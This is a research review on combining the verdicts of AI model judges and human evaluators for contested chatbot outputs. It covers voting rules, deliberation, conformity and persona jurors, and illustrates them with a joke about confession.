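Ullah and Serwadda chose unanimity because a wrong query can silently distort analyses and later decisions, while a rejected one only goes to a human reviewer. They did not compare it with majority voting, so their results do not show which rule is better. For the confession joke, a developer could similarly send any reply that a model rejects to a panel of people. Replies that every model accepts would still need spot checks, because the models may all miss an objection that matters to some users.

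### A faulty judge or a dissenting one

One faulty judge can also distort the result when a panel averages its scores. If three models score a reply 4, 4 and 0, the average is 2.7. The zero may be the third model's real opinion, or it may mean that the model refused to answer or that the software could not read its reply. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) found in *ROPOLL* that software failed to read an average of 0.6% of model judges' replies on one benchmark and 3.4% on another. The smallest model's failure rate reached 33%.

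They recommend replacing the average with the geometric median. When judges score a reply on several criteria, each judge's scores can be treated as a point in space, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. With one criterion and three judges, it is the ordinary median, which in this example is 4. With several criteria, it can also limit the influence of a judge whose scores look plausible individually but are very unusual in combination.

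To test the geometric median, Acharya and colleagues deliberately corrupted some of the scores from panels of three judges. When they replaced 30% of one panel's scores with random extremes, the geometric median had a typical error of 1.18 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with about 1.45 for the average. With no artificial corruption, its error was at most 6.4% larger than the average's. The geometric median therefore protects against corrupted scores with little loss of accuracy when scores are not artificially corrupted, but the corruption rate in this test was far above most of the natural failure rates. With three judges, it can also tolerate only one bad score.

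Taking the median is meant to handle software errors, but on a contested output it also hides sincere dissent. If two people on a panel of three score the confession joke 4 and a practising Catholic scores it 0, the median is again 4. A developer should remove scores that result from technical failures before combining the rest, and should publish the spread of the remaining scores beside the median.

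### Keeping the weaker judges

Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, argues that dropping judges that are much weaker than the others can be a mistake when the developer wants to know how confident to be in a verdict. A judge that is usually wrong is still useful if the developer knows to reverse its votes, and a weak judge's disagreement can signal that an item is difficult.

Li compared small panels of the most accurate judges with full panels of 38 to 174 judges on four benchmarks. The small panels gave more accurate verdicts. On one benchmark, the panel of the best five judges was right 79.3% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the full panel of 38. Li then calibrated both kinds of panel, using labelled examples to turn their votes into probabilities, and the full panels usually gave the better probabilities. On another benchmark, the average penalty for assigning a low probability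 to the correct answer was 0.006 for the full panel and 0.013 for the small one.

These penalties look implausibly small. On the benchmark with 38 judges, a simple majority vote was right 70.4% of the time, yet its average penalty after calibration was 0.023. Each wrong verdict adds at least 0.69 to the total, so calibration would have had to raise accuracy to about 97%. Rescaling a panel's votes could hardly do that unless nearly all the correct answers had the same label, in which case always predicting that label would work just as well. The figures are weak support for Li's theoretical argument, though it does not depend on them.

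Li limits the advice to tasks with labelled answers, which contested outputs lack. The nearest substitute would be to have large human panels rate a sample of jokes, then learn to use the models' votes to predict what share of people will accept a joke. A model that objects to every joke about religion would not improve these predictions, but one that objects mainly when believers do could, even if it usually disagreed with the majority.

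Qian, Sun and colleagues, in *Who can we trust?*, avoid the cost of human labels by estimating a ranking of texts and the reliability of each model judge together, using only the judges' comparisons. They report that, on standard tests of text quality, this works consistently better than treating all judges equally. The estimated reliabilities closely matched how consistent the judges were, for example whether a judge that preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. But the method assumes there is one ranking to find. If two groups of judges rank jokes differently because they apply different values, the smaller group could look unreliable.

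### Lower scores in the same order

*Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) found that doctors and models can disagree about how good an answer is while largely agreeing about which answers are better. The study used real cases from South African public hospitals. Pairs of doctors agreed on a diagnosis for each case and then scored another diagnosis against their own. They scored 330 diagnoses, most of them written by AI models. A panel of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored the same diagnoses, with the doctors' own diagnosis and reasoning as a reference.

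The models were stricter than the doctors. Their average scores ranged from 2.5 to 3.3 out of 5, depending on whether they were scoring accuracy, safety or another quality, while the doctors' ranged from 3.0 to 3.7. But the two panels ranked eight sources of diagnoses in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.78, which means they agreed on the order of about 25 of the 28 pairs. Rao and Callison-Burch also found that Jev and the language models scored lower than people on six of seven benchmarks with graded criteria.

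This difference matters if a developer uses a fixed cut-off. Suppose people would give a chatbot's jokes an average of 3.4 and a model panel gives them 2.8. A developer who blocks everything below 3 would block many jokes that people find acceptable. The same panel might still reliably show which of two chatbot versions tells better jokes. Rouillard and colleagues corrected the models' strictness by using the doctors' scores to learn how to convert the models' scores. This brought the two sets of scores closer together and left the ranking almost unchanged.

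The model panel also made dangerous mistakes less often than a second group of doctors. When the first doctors rated a diagnosis as risky, the panel called it safe 4.2% of the time, compared with 16.7% for the second group. But the second group judged only 30 diagnoses, and its rate reflects at most two mistakes. The panel was also not clearly safer than its individual members. At least one model made this kind of mistake in eight cases, and most of the models made it in five of those. o3 alone had an error rate of 3.2%.

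### When each judge is close to guessing

Judges of research proposals have no reference like the one experts provided for every diagnosis in the medical panel, because nobody yet knows which project will succeed. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the labels in which the researchers reported strong confidence.

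This left 92 pairs, on which experienced researchers agree an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time.

Fable's score is imprecise because the test had only 92 pairs. Random guessing would score 60% or more about 4% of the time. The test is also weak evidence of how models handle evenly divided opinion, because Baig and colleagues designed it to favour pairs on which researchers agreed. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough time to think. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable used little text to reason and could not search the web.

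Adding votes may not help much even if each judge is right about 60% of the time, and it cannot help at all if each judge is only guessing. Nine independent judges with that accuracy would reach 73% by majority vote, but judges with errors as correlated as those in Kohli's tests would gain much less. A developer should therefore test how well one model predicts users' opinions of religious jokes before paying for nine. If its predictions are no better than guesses, the money would be better spent on asking users.

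## Language models that deliberate or answer as members of a group

Model judges that vote separately cannot correct each other's mistakes. Some developers therefore let them read each other's reasons and answer again, or tell each one to answer as a different kind of person. Both ideas come from research on people, which found that discussion can bring out facts only some members know, and that racially mixed juries can make fewer factual errors than all-white ones. The evidence that models benefit in the same way is mixed for discussion, and there is very little evidence that they benefit from a more varied group.

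### A deliberation protocol

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, built a panel that looks for errors in long mathematical solutions. Software first divides the solution into numbered steps, and the panel then works as follows:

1. Each model judge reads the solution separately and lists the errors it finds, with the step, an explanation, a severity rating and a quotation as evidence.
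2. Another model, the moderator, picks a judge to speak and names a disagreement to address.
3. That judge rereads the solution, then agrees, objects with evidence, reports a new error or withdraws a claim. Every judge speaks at least once per round.
4. The moderator updates a record of where the judges stand, which takes the place of a second vote.
5. The discussion stops when everyone agrees, when a full round brings no new argument, when the judges start repeating themselves, or at a fixed limit on turns.
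6. The moderator writes the verdict. An error counts if a majority endorsed it, or if one judge reported it and nobody disputed it. The verdict also lists dissenting views.

The moderator sees the discussion but not the problem or the solution. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a moderator with its own opinion of the solution would become an extra juror and could silence a dissenter by never calling on it. They did not test whether hiding the solution helps. On two panels, changing only the moderator moved the score by 2.6 and 3.7 points, so a moderator can affect the verdict even without seeing the problem or the solution.

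Counting undisputed errors makes sense in mathematics, where any judge can recheck each step, but it would be riskier for the confession joke. An objection such as "this trivialises a sacrament" might go undisputed because nobody can refute it, even if most of the panel would still accept the joke.

### Discussion compared with merging separate findings

Wang and colleagues tested six panels on 200 solutions to recent competition problems in which people had marked the faulty steps. They compared discussion with two simpler methods that use only the judges' separate lists of flagged steps. One counts a step as faulty if most judges flagged it, and the other if any judge did. The scores combine the share of faulty steps caught with the share of sound steps left alone, and 100 is perfect.

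| Panel | Best single judge | Most judges flagged it | Any judge flagged it | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and four other leading models | 83.9 | 75.0 | 81.5 | 84.4 |
| The same panel without GPT-5.4 | 73.7 | 70.5 | 82.0 | 81.7 |
| Five large open-weight models | 69.4 | 59.3 | 79.3 | 80.2 |
| Five smaller open-weight models | 65.4 | 54.9 | 79.4 | 80.8 |
| Three copies of gpt-oss-120b | 69.3 | 67.4 | 80.2 | 82.3 |
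| Three copies of Qwen3.6-27B | 60.7 | 54.5 | 73.5 | 72.5 |

Discussion scored higher than merging all the findings on four panels and lower on two. The difference was never more than 2.9 points, and the margin of error on a panel's score was about 3 points. Most of the improvement over a single judge therefore came from having several judges search separately. Wang and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and they see discussion as mainly useful for removing duplicates and settling contradictions, which the scores did not measure.

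Majority voting did badly because the judges seldom flagged the same step. This also explains why three copies of one model did so much better than one, although Kohli found that adding model judges brought few extra effective votes on short classification questions. A long solution has many places where a judge can overlook an error, and each reading misses different errors. Extra readings should help less with a two-sentence joke, which has little to overlook. But if a developer asks for possible objections to the joke instead of a verdict, a majority rule would discard any objection that only one judge raised.

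Panels of models that discuss a case are not always more accurate than a single judge. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, gave three copies of a model different roles and had them check whether evidence supported a claim. Across six benchmarks, the panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 points above a single judge's to 4.4 points below it. The panel was reliably better on two benchmarks and reliably worse on one, and the results on the other three were unclear. The panel and the single judge used different versions of the model, so the discussion may not have caused all of these differences.

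### Facts that only one member has

Discussion should help most when members know different things. Li, Naito and Shirado tested this in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), using 65 tasks like the job-candidate experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues. In one task, four members choose where to send people in an emergency. All of them know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to the hill, so the hill looks like a poor choice. Only one member knows that a dam is about to release water towards the bridge to the west, and only one other knows that a fire has blocked a supply truck heading for the tunnel to the east. They can see that the hill is best only if they combine what they know.

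Groups of models chose correctly 30.1% of the time on average across 15 models, compared with 80.7% for a single model with all the facts. The groups could use a fact once a member had mentioned it, but they tended to settle on the information every member already had without seeking facts that only some might have. Exchanging information in a more structured way improved the results substantially.

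Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to people.

| Correct choices | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion, facts divided | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| After discussion, facts divided | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| Each member has all the facts | 60.4% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed a little over half of the gap for people and just under a third of it for GPT-4.1. Discussion therefore helped models pool evidence, but less than it helped people in this comparison. People are not especially good at pooling evidence either. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which human groups spent far more time on facts they shared than on facts only one member had.

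Model judges usually all receive the same text, so they have few new facts to tell each other, and a developer who has extra context can give it to every judge. Human raters can bring knowledge of their own. For example, a practising Catholic may know things about confession that are not on the form.

### Agreement without persuasion

Discussion can make judges agree even when they have nothing new to tell one another. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven companies decide whether pieces of code were correct. Each model then saw the other six verdicts with short reasons and decided again. On the 291 pieces with usable answers in every round, unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round, but the majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. When a model changed its verdict after seeing a clear majority among the others, it moved towards that majority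 96.3% of the time.

To find out why, Shu repeated the second round with different information. The results below cover the 280 pieces of code with usable answers in every version.

| What the judges received before deciding again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| (First verdicts) | 43.2% |
| Only a request to look again | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts presented as the other judges' | 78.2% |
| The others' real verdicts without reasons | 89.6% |
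| The others' real verdicts with reasons | 93.9% |

Most of the agreement appeared even when the judges saw nothing from one another. Seeing one another's reasons added only 4.3 percentage points. Showing judges random verdicts produced less unanimity than simply having them look again, but nearly nine in ten changes of verdict still went towards the side the random majority favoured.

Over three rounds, the panel lost dissent that could have warned of errors. At first, its majority was wrong on 24 pieces of code, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After the third round, it was wrong on 22, with no dissent on any of them. The same process could turn a four-to-three split on the confession joke into a unanimous verdict without any judge offering a new reason, and the developer would no longer know that the joke divides opinion.

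The true effect on divisive cases could be larger or smaller, because the study excluded many of them. Shu removed 277 of the original 600 pieces of code after the first round of debate because at least one judge's reply was unreadable. Before the debate, the panel had split four to three on 31.1% of the excluded pieces, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. One model was involved in almost all of the exclusions, but the jump to unanimity also appeared without that model. A developer who drops unreadable replies could likewise lose the outputs that most need a panel.

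An automatic stopping rule does not solve this problem. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) estimate the distribution of the judges' accuracy after each round and end the debate when the largest gap between the new distribution and the previous one stays small. They report that debating judges were significantly more accurate than a majority vote, and the rule saves computing time. But Shu's panel settled on its answers almost at once, mistakes included, so such a rule would probably have ended its debate early without catching them.

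Hu, Tan and colleagues also prove that debate improves on the first majority vote under certain assumptions, including that each task has a single true interpretation and that at least one judge starts from it. The proof does not apply to the confession joke, because a Catholic's reading and a comedian's reading can both be reasonable.

Models can also fail to agree. Ersoz (2026), in *12 Angry AI Agents*, gave twelve copies of a model the characters from the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit. A verdict had to be unanimous, and the jury hung in 17 of 18 runs. GPT-4o's jurors changed about one vote per run whatever their instructions. Llama 4 Scout's jurors changed two votes on average, and six when told to keep an open mind.

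The jurors' assigned characters probably explain much of the difference from Shu's panel. Each juror's instructions specified its biases, and in most runs its starting vote too, so a juror that gave way was departing from its instructions. Ersoz attributes GPT-4o's rigidity to heavier safety training, but the two models differ in many other ways, and each condition had only three runs. Still, the experiment suggests that instructions can determine whether a panel of models reaches a verdict.

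### A lone model and its allies

Several teams have adapted Asch's experiment, in which people often repeated a wrong answer that everyone else had given. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models switched from their own answer to this one 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% when told to reason first. Asch's participants conformed far more often, though the tasks were too different for a close comparison.

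That does not mean models are more independent than people, because conformity depends heavily on how plausible the other answer is. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, to fill a gap in a sentence. They then gave each model a choice of words and told it that other participants had all picked a word the model itself chose less often.

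Ten such participants made the model choose a word 49 percentage points more often if it sometimes wrote that word unprompted. The increase was 30 points for a word the model had never written but that meant much the same as the word it chose most often, and zero for a word with a very different meaning. Five participants had nearly as much influence as ten. "Acceptable" and "unacceptable" are both plausible verdicts on the confession joke, so other participants may easily change a model's verdict on it, although an experiment on ten sentences cannot establish that.

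Having an ally sharply reduced conformity among Asch's participants, but it works less reliably for models. Soffer and colleagues put the models and the other participants into groups, some as arbitrary as "Blue" and "Green", and added one ally who gave the right answer.

| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the model's group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
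| From the other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

An ally from the same group as the majority made almost no difference. An ally from the opposite group made the models more likely to side with their own group, even when that group was wrong. Most of these effects disappeared when the models reasoned first. Earlier studies that Soffer and colleagues review also report mixed results. On visual tasks, a few correct answers from others reduced conformity, but on multiple-choice questions a single correct ally increased it in most of the models. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, a 2025 paper that introduced the BenchForm test, found that one model, Qwen2-72B, conformed more often when one of its six peers broke with the majority (39.9%) than when none did (30.0%).

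A developer can guarantee some dissent by telling one model to object. The survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) describes a system in which a critic plays devil's advocate against another model's score, and concludes that this improves judgments. In Ji's panel, rewriting the roles to put scepticism first raised accuracy by 5 to 6 points in two comparisons, but the first result was not significant once Ji corrected for the number of rewrites tested.

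Nemeth and colleagues found that sincere dissent stimulated more original thinking in people than assigned dissent did. These model studies did not compare the two. A critic told to object to everything may uncover a mistake, but its objection is not evidence that an output is contested, because it would object to any output.

Letting another model side with dissenters can lower accuracy. *Minority Sentinel* (Shu, 2026) describes a model that read the whole debate and could overturn the majority. Only 42.7% of its reversals were correct, and overall accuracy fell by 1.37 points. A more cautious trained system was right in 81.2% of its reversals.

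### Testing the decision rule

In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) varied the decision rule. Groups of three copies of a Llama 3 model discussed questions until more than half, more than 66%, or all of them agreed. The threshold made little difference. On each of six sets of questions, the results under the three rules were within 3.5 points of each other, and no rule was consistently best. In a group of three, two votes are enough for both "more than half" and "more than 66%", so the experiment compared only two distinct rules.

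The differences were larger between these groups, which had to reach agreement, and groups that discussed for at least three rounds and then voted on competing answers. The groups that voted scored 54.8% on murder mysteries, compared with 28.4% for those that had to agree. The groups that had to agree did slightly better on tests of knowledge. They also stopped after 1.4 rounds on average, compared with 3.4 for the groups that voted, so the decision rule may have affected scores partly by changing how long the groups talked. In a separate test, adding rounds before the vote slightly reduced accuracy.

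When models could vote for as many answers as they liked, 59% of debates ended without a decision, often because the models voted for every answer. A developer who lets model judges vote for every acceptable reply could have the same problem.

All the questions in this experiment had correct answers, and the models were old and small by current standards. *L-MAD* (2026) uses similar thresholds for legal reasoning, but its unanimity rule drops to a two-thirds majority when time runs out, which avoids a hung panel by design. None of these experiments shows which rule suits a panel of models judging a contested output.

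### Discussion of values

Most of the evidence above concerns errors that somebody can check, but *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compares how models judge moral dilemmas alone and in groups. After discussion, the models gave more utilitarian judgments, meaning they were more accepting of harm to some people for a better overall result. No new fact had emerged to make the group's answer more correct. A developer who replaces single judges with a debating panel could therefore unintentionally change the values behind the verdicts.

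Discussion looks more useful for questions about what a particular society accepts, which can have factual answers. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two models exchanged feedback once on questions about cultural norms. They were more accurate than the same models working alone in 19 of 21 settings, by about 7 points on average. For the confession joke, this supports letting models discuss "Would most Catholics in this country accept it?" but not "Is it acceptable?"

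### Persona jurors compared with real people

A persona juror is a language model told to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a 45-year-old Black woman with a college degree. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) compared such answers from 23 open-weight models with those of 971 people who had rated texts for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness. They compared the full distribution of each group's ratings with the distribution the model predicted.

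Without a persona, the models' ratings were closer to those of white and college-educated people than to those of other groups. In models trained to follow instructions, adding a persona slightly improved the match for white people and for men, but worsened it for Black people, Asian people and women. The match worsened most for ratings of offensiveness. Asking for a Black person's rating moved the prediction away from real Black raters by the equivalent of shifting about 30% of the answers one step on the five-point scale. Larger models did not benefit more from personas. Versions of the models without instruction training moved closer to every group when given personas, so instruction training may be a cause of the worse matches.

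The models' errors looked like stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters found the comments 0.052 more offensive than average, but the Black persona raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the female persona raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Asian raters found the emails slightly less polite than average, but the models predicted that they would find them more polite.

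Models given personas can also understate disagreement within a group. Four women rated an angry comment about politicians who control women's bodies. Two called it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one chose the top. Llama 70B, answering as a woman, put 84% of its prediction on "not offensive at all" and almost nothing on the top half. Four people are a tiny sample, but other work suggests the same. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests on the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Large models mostly shared people's overall preferences but expressed them almost without exception, while people were divided. The models' answers also changed with the language of the question, the persona and the framing.

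*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found no consistent bias against particular groups, unlike some other studies. Models disagreed with people most on the texts that people also disagreed about, and the gains from personas were too small to justify the risk of stereotyping. Occhipinti and colleagues had only about six ratings per text, so one or two people often represented a whole group on a given text. Their results are therefore more reliable when averaged over thousands of texts than for any single text.

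Personas have worked better in some settings. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), model judges assessed disputed factual claims. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, giving the judges personas raised their agreement with people from 52.2% to 64.7%. When two AI debaters argued opposite sides, agreement was 67.9% without personas and 66.1% with them, so hearing both sides helped at least as much as the personas did.

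None of these studies repeats Sommers's comparison by counting the facts and errors in mixed and uniform persona panels. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) covers a similar subject. It gives criminal cases to persona jurors, whose verdicts followed ideology and sympathy with the defendant, but the jurors don't deliberate. Telling a model that its fellow panelists belong to another group might trigger the group loyalty that Soffer and colleagues observed, instead of the extra care that Sommers saw in white jurors.

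### What a simulated member can contribute

The best argument for persona jurors is that they make it cheap to look for problems early. Wang and colleagues' panel of three copies of gpt-oss-120b cost about six cents per solution, including the discussion. At that price, a developer could collect reactions to every draft of a reply from hundreds of personas, including ones that represent people who are hard to recruit. Personas can also read hateful material that would distress human raters. For the confession joke, they might point out that the punchline could remind some readers of real financial scandals in the Church, a connection that a small team had missed.

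An objection found this way is useful even if the persona misjudges how common it is, because the developer can ask real people about it. The developer should still expect personas to raise some stereotyped objections and miss some real ones. For example, a persona told to be a practising Catholic may object to any joke about a sacrament, though many parishioners tell such jokes themselves.

Even an accurate persona gives the group it imitates no say in the decision. A Catholic rater can refuse to take part, complain that the question on the form is the wrong one, or raise an objection that nobody expected. The developer writes the persona's instructions, chooses the model and can rerun it until it produces the answer they want. Jury learning has a similar weakness, since its jurors never see the new text. But it at least predicts their votes from labels that real people gave.

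Surveys do not give participants much power either, and many AI products reach users without any panel. Personas may be better than relying on one employee's guess. But the developer should describe the personas' output as a model's prediction, not as the opinion of Catholics, and Occhipinti and colleagues warn against using personas instead of recruiting people from the groups concerned.

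## Designing a panel for one contested output

A persona juror cannot represent the people it imitates, so the panel that judges the confession joke should consist of people. The developer has to decide what to ask them, whom to recruit, how they vote, and what happens if they cannot agree. Tests of raters and models support some of these choices, but others rest on research about courts and mock juries that nobody has repeated with evaluators.

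### The question and the population

Before the panel votes, someone who knows Catholic practice should check what the reply implies about confession, and a few trial raters should check that the form is clear. The form can then contain one question: "Is it acceptable to you that the chatbot gives this reply to anyone who asks for a joke about confession?" The words "to you" make clear that members should give their own view, not guess what other people think. If the developer draws the members at random, their own views are enough to estimate the share of users who would accept the joke. This follows from how random sampling works, so it holds for evaluators as well as jurors.

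Some members may think that either answer is reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) finds that making raters pick one answer in such cases captures less information than letting them mark every reasonable one. Twelve members who all find both answers reasonable could split six to six on a forced choice, and so could six firm supporters and six firm opponents. The developer can tell these panels apart by asking each member to choose and then asking whether the other answer would also be reasonable. The form should leave out a middle option such as "acceptable with a warning" because mock juries may have used a middle verdict as a compromise, though this is a tentative inference from courtroom research.

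The panel should represent the chatbot's users, since one policy will cover all of them. A different population could give a different verdict. In the DICES ratings of chatbot replies, in-house safety experts disagreed with the raters' majority on about a third of conversations. The choice of population still matters when the judge is a model. *Whose Gold?* (2026) tested three model judges on items where most experts preferred one answer and most crowd raters preferred another. All three agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts. One agreed with the crowd on 46.3% of these items and with the experts on 34.0%.

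### Members and size

If practising Catholics make up a tenth of users and are the people most likely to object, a random panel of twelve may well include none of them. The developer can instead reserve three seats for practising Catholics and nine for other users, and draw both sets at random. Religious practice is a better basis for reserved seats here than age or race. Race only weakly predicted votes in a mock-jury experiment. In tests on raters, knowing a person's demographic groups improved predictions of their toxicity scores less than knowing their past ratings did.

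With three seats, a Catholic who objects may also have an ally. In conformity experiments, people conformed less often on matters of opinion when someone else shared their view. Applying this to evaluators is an inference, and the effect matters only if members can see each other's votes.

Models would be a poor substitute for more people. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, gave 32 models short reasoning tasks that many people had already answered. On three sets of tasks, the models together reproduced the split in human opinion about as accurately as 2.3, 3.4 and 3.75 randomly chosen people would. The researchers estimate that adding more models like these would never raise the figure above 4.0. If the same held for jokes, the developer would learn more about the split from four extra users than from any number of such models.

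### Separate votes first

Each member should vote and write down a reason before learning who else is on the panel. In Sommers's mock juries, white jurors' votes varied with the jury's racial make-up before anyone had spoken. In Asch's experiments, people went along with the majority much less when they wrote their answers privately. Neither set of experiments involved evaluators, but voting privately takes almost no extra effort.

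The developer should then read the reasons. If one member rejected the joke after missing the user's request, the developer can point out the request to all members and hold a second private vote. If all the objections concern values, discussion is harder to justify. In criminal trials, the side with more votes on the first ballot usually won, and discussion pushed mock jurors' punishment ratings towards the ends of the scale. A panel of models became far more unanimous after discussion, but its accuracy hardly changed. This is direct evidence about model evaluators, but not about human ones.

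If members still want to answer one another, software could show each distinct reason once, without names or a count of supporters. This suggestion is inferred from research on how minorities persuade juries and has not been tested. The first vote should remain the estimate of users' opinions unless a factual correction explains later changes.

### Twelve votes and several verdicts

Suppose eight of the nine other users accept the joke, and all three Catholics reject it. The verdict depends on the decision rule.

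| Decision rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | Accepted, 8–4 |
| Two thirds | Accepted, with no vote to spare |
| All twelve | No verdict |
| Majority in each group | Rejected |
| Equal weight for each group | 44% acceptance |
| Votes weighted to match users, a tenth of them Catholic | 80% acceptance |

The 44% is the average of 89% acceptance among the other users and 0% among the Catholics, so it would be a sensible estimate if half the users were Catholic. If Catholics make up a share c of users, the estimated acceptance is (1 − c) × 8/9, which falls below half only when c is above about 44%. Only a tenth of this chatbot's users are Catholic, so equal weighting is a poor way to estimate what its users think. A developer might still choose it because a joke about a sacrament affects Catholics more than other people, but should then say that it gives that tenth of users half the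 weight.

Three votes are also very weak evidence of how Catholics in general would vote. If 29% of practising Catholics would reject the joke, three chosen at random would all reject it about 2.5% of the time (0.29^3). The usual 95% interval for the rejection rate after three rejections out of three therefore runs from about 29% to 100%. Six rejections out of six would raise the lower end to 54%, which would be reasonable evidence that most Catholics object.

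A rule that requires a majority in each group is risky for the same reason. Even if 70% of Catholics would accept the joke, at least two of three randomly chosen Catholics would reject it 21.6% of the time, and their votes would block it.

The votes are better evidence that the groups differ. If religion made no difference and four of the twelve members rejected the joke, all three Catholics would be among those four only 1.8% of the time. This calculation is fair because the developer chose the groups before seeing any votes. Someone who instead searched the results by age, region and politics would probably find a striking pattern by chance.

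For this joke, it would be wrong to treat the Catholics' votes as either a veto or noise.

The evidence better supports a rule that lets the panel end without a verdict. The developer could require eight votes to accept the joke, including most of the Catholics and most of the others, and eight votes to reject it. Any other result, including this one, would leave the panel hung. X's Community Notes similarly requires support from both sides of a divide, and fewer notes received a verdict after X adopted that requirement, so a developer should expect hung panels. The Community Notes evidence comes from evaluators rather than from courts, the source of the case for unanimity.

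### When every criterion passes but the joke fails

When a rubric has several criteria, the same votes can support opposite verdicts. Ana, Ben and Chloe, the evaluators in the earlier example, agree that a joke must meet two criteria to be acceptable.

| Evaluator | Mocks the institution, not believers | Suits an unknown user | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
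| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |

Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described it in 1986 for courts with several judges, according to *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009). In the standard example, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Most judges can find a valid contract, and most can find a breach, while only one finds both. The court then holds the defendant liable if it counts votes on each issue, but not if it counts votes on liability.

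*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a starker case with three criteria. Three workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each thinks that one condition for buying it fails, but each names a different one. Every condition therefore passes by two votes to one, although all three workers oppose the purchase. A panel that votes separately on three criteria could likewise release a joke that every evaluator would block.

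List and Pettit also prove that no clever way of counting removes the problem. For questions linked like these, no method can do all of the following:

- accept any combination of views that the members could consistently hold
- always return a complete and consistent set of answers
- give every member equal weight
- settle each question by the same method, using only the votes on that question

If the panel counts votes on each criterion, it gives up the last condition, because the votes on "acceptable" no longer decide whether the joke is acceptable. If it counts only final verdicts, the developer gets no agreed reason for a rejection.

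The paradox need not be rare. If evaluators pass a joke on each criterion 70% of the time, independently of each other and of the other criterion, a panel of three accepts 61.5% of jokes when it votes on each criterion separately and 48.5% when it votes on the final verdict. The two methods therefore disagree on 13% of jokes. They disagree more often in larger panels, because a majority of a very large panel would almost certainly pass the joke on each criterion, but only about 49% of members would accept it (0.7 × 0.7).

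For the confession joke, the developer can mostly avoid the problem by settling facts beforehand and asking the panel for one overall verdict. As List notes, majority voting on a single yes-or-no question cannot contradict itself. The developer can still publish the members' views on each criterion as reasons, without using them to calculate the verdict. This advice follows from logic and applies equally to judges and evaluators.

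### What to do with a hung panel

Although a court treats a hung jury as a failed trial, the panel's split is useful to the developer because it suggests that users disagree about the joke and that religion is a factor. The causes of deadlock in felony trials also give the developer a reason to examine the joke before blaming a rater, though only by analogy.

One way to handle disagreement is to escalate to someone with more knowledge or authority. This works if the members disagree about what the reply means or how to read the rubric. If they disagree over values, it replaces twelve opinions with one. It may also favour one side, since the experts in DICES were usually stricter than the raters.

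Escalating to a stronger model has a similar limit. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) describes a system that passes uncertain cases from cheaper model judges to stronger ones and guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people. But if 60% of users would accept a joke and 40% would not, no single verdict can agree with a randomly chosen user more than 60% of the time.

A larger panel helps when the original one was too small to show which way users lean, but not when users are divided. Suppose 60% of users would accept a joke and either verdict requires two thirds of the vote, leaving aside the separate majorities for each group. A random panel of twelve hangs about half the time, and a panel of sixty hangs about 82% of the time, because its vote is more likely to fall close to 60%. For the confession joke, the main uncertainty is about Catholics, so recruiting thirty more of them would be more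 useful than convening a second panel of twelve. The added recruits would reduce the margin of error for that group to about 17 percentage points either way if Catholics were evenly divided.

The chatbot has to reply to users in the meantime, so the developer needs a default. For example, the chatbot could tell a milder joke about confession and offer a sharper one if the user wants it. This leaves more of the decision to the person who asked, although it would not satisfy someone who thinks a machine should never joke about a sacrament. The developer has to choose the default, like the decision rule, before seeing the votes.

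Publishing the split costs little and can accompany any of these responses. A report on the joke could read:

> Twelve users judged this reply separately. Eight of the nine who are not practising Catholics accepted it, and all three practising Catholics rejected it. Three people are too few to estimate how many Catholics would object (95% interval: 29% to 100%). The panel reached no verdict, so the chatbot will use its default reply.

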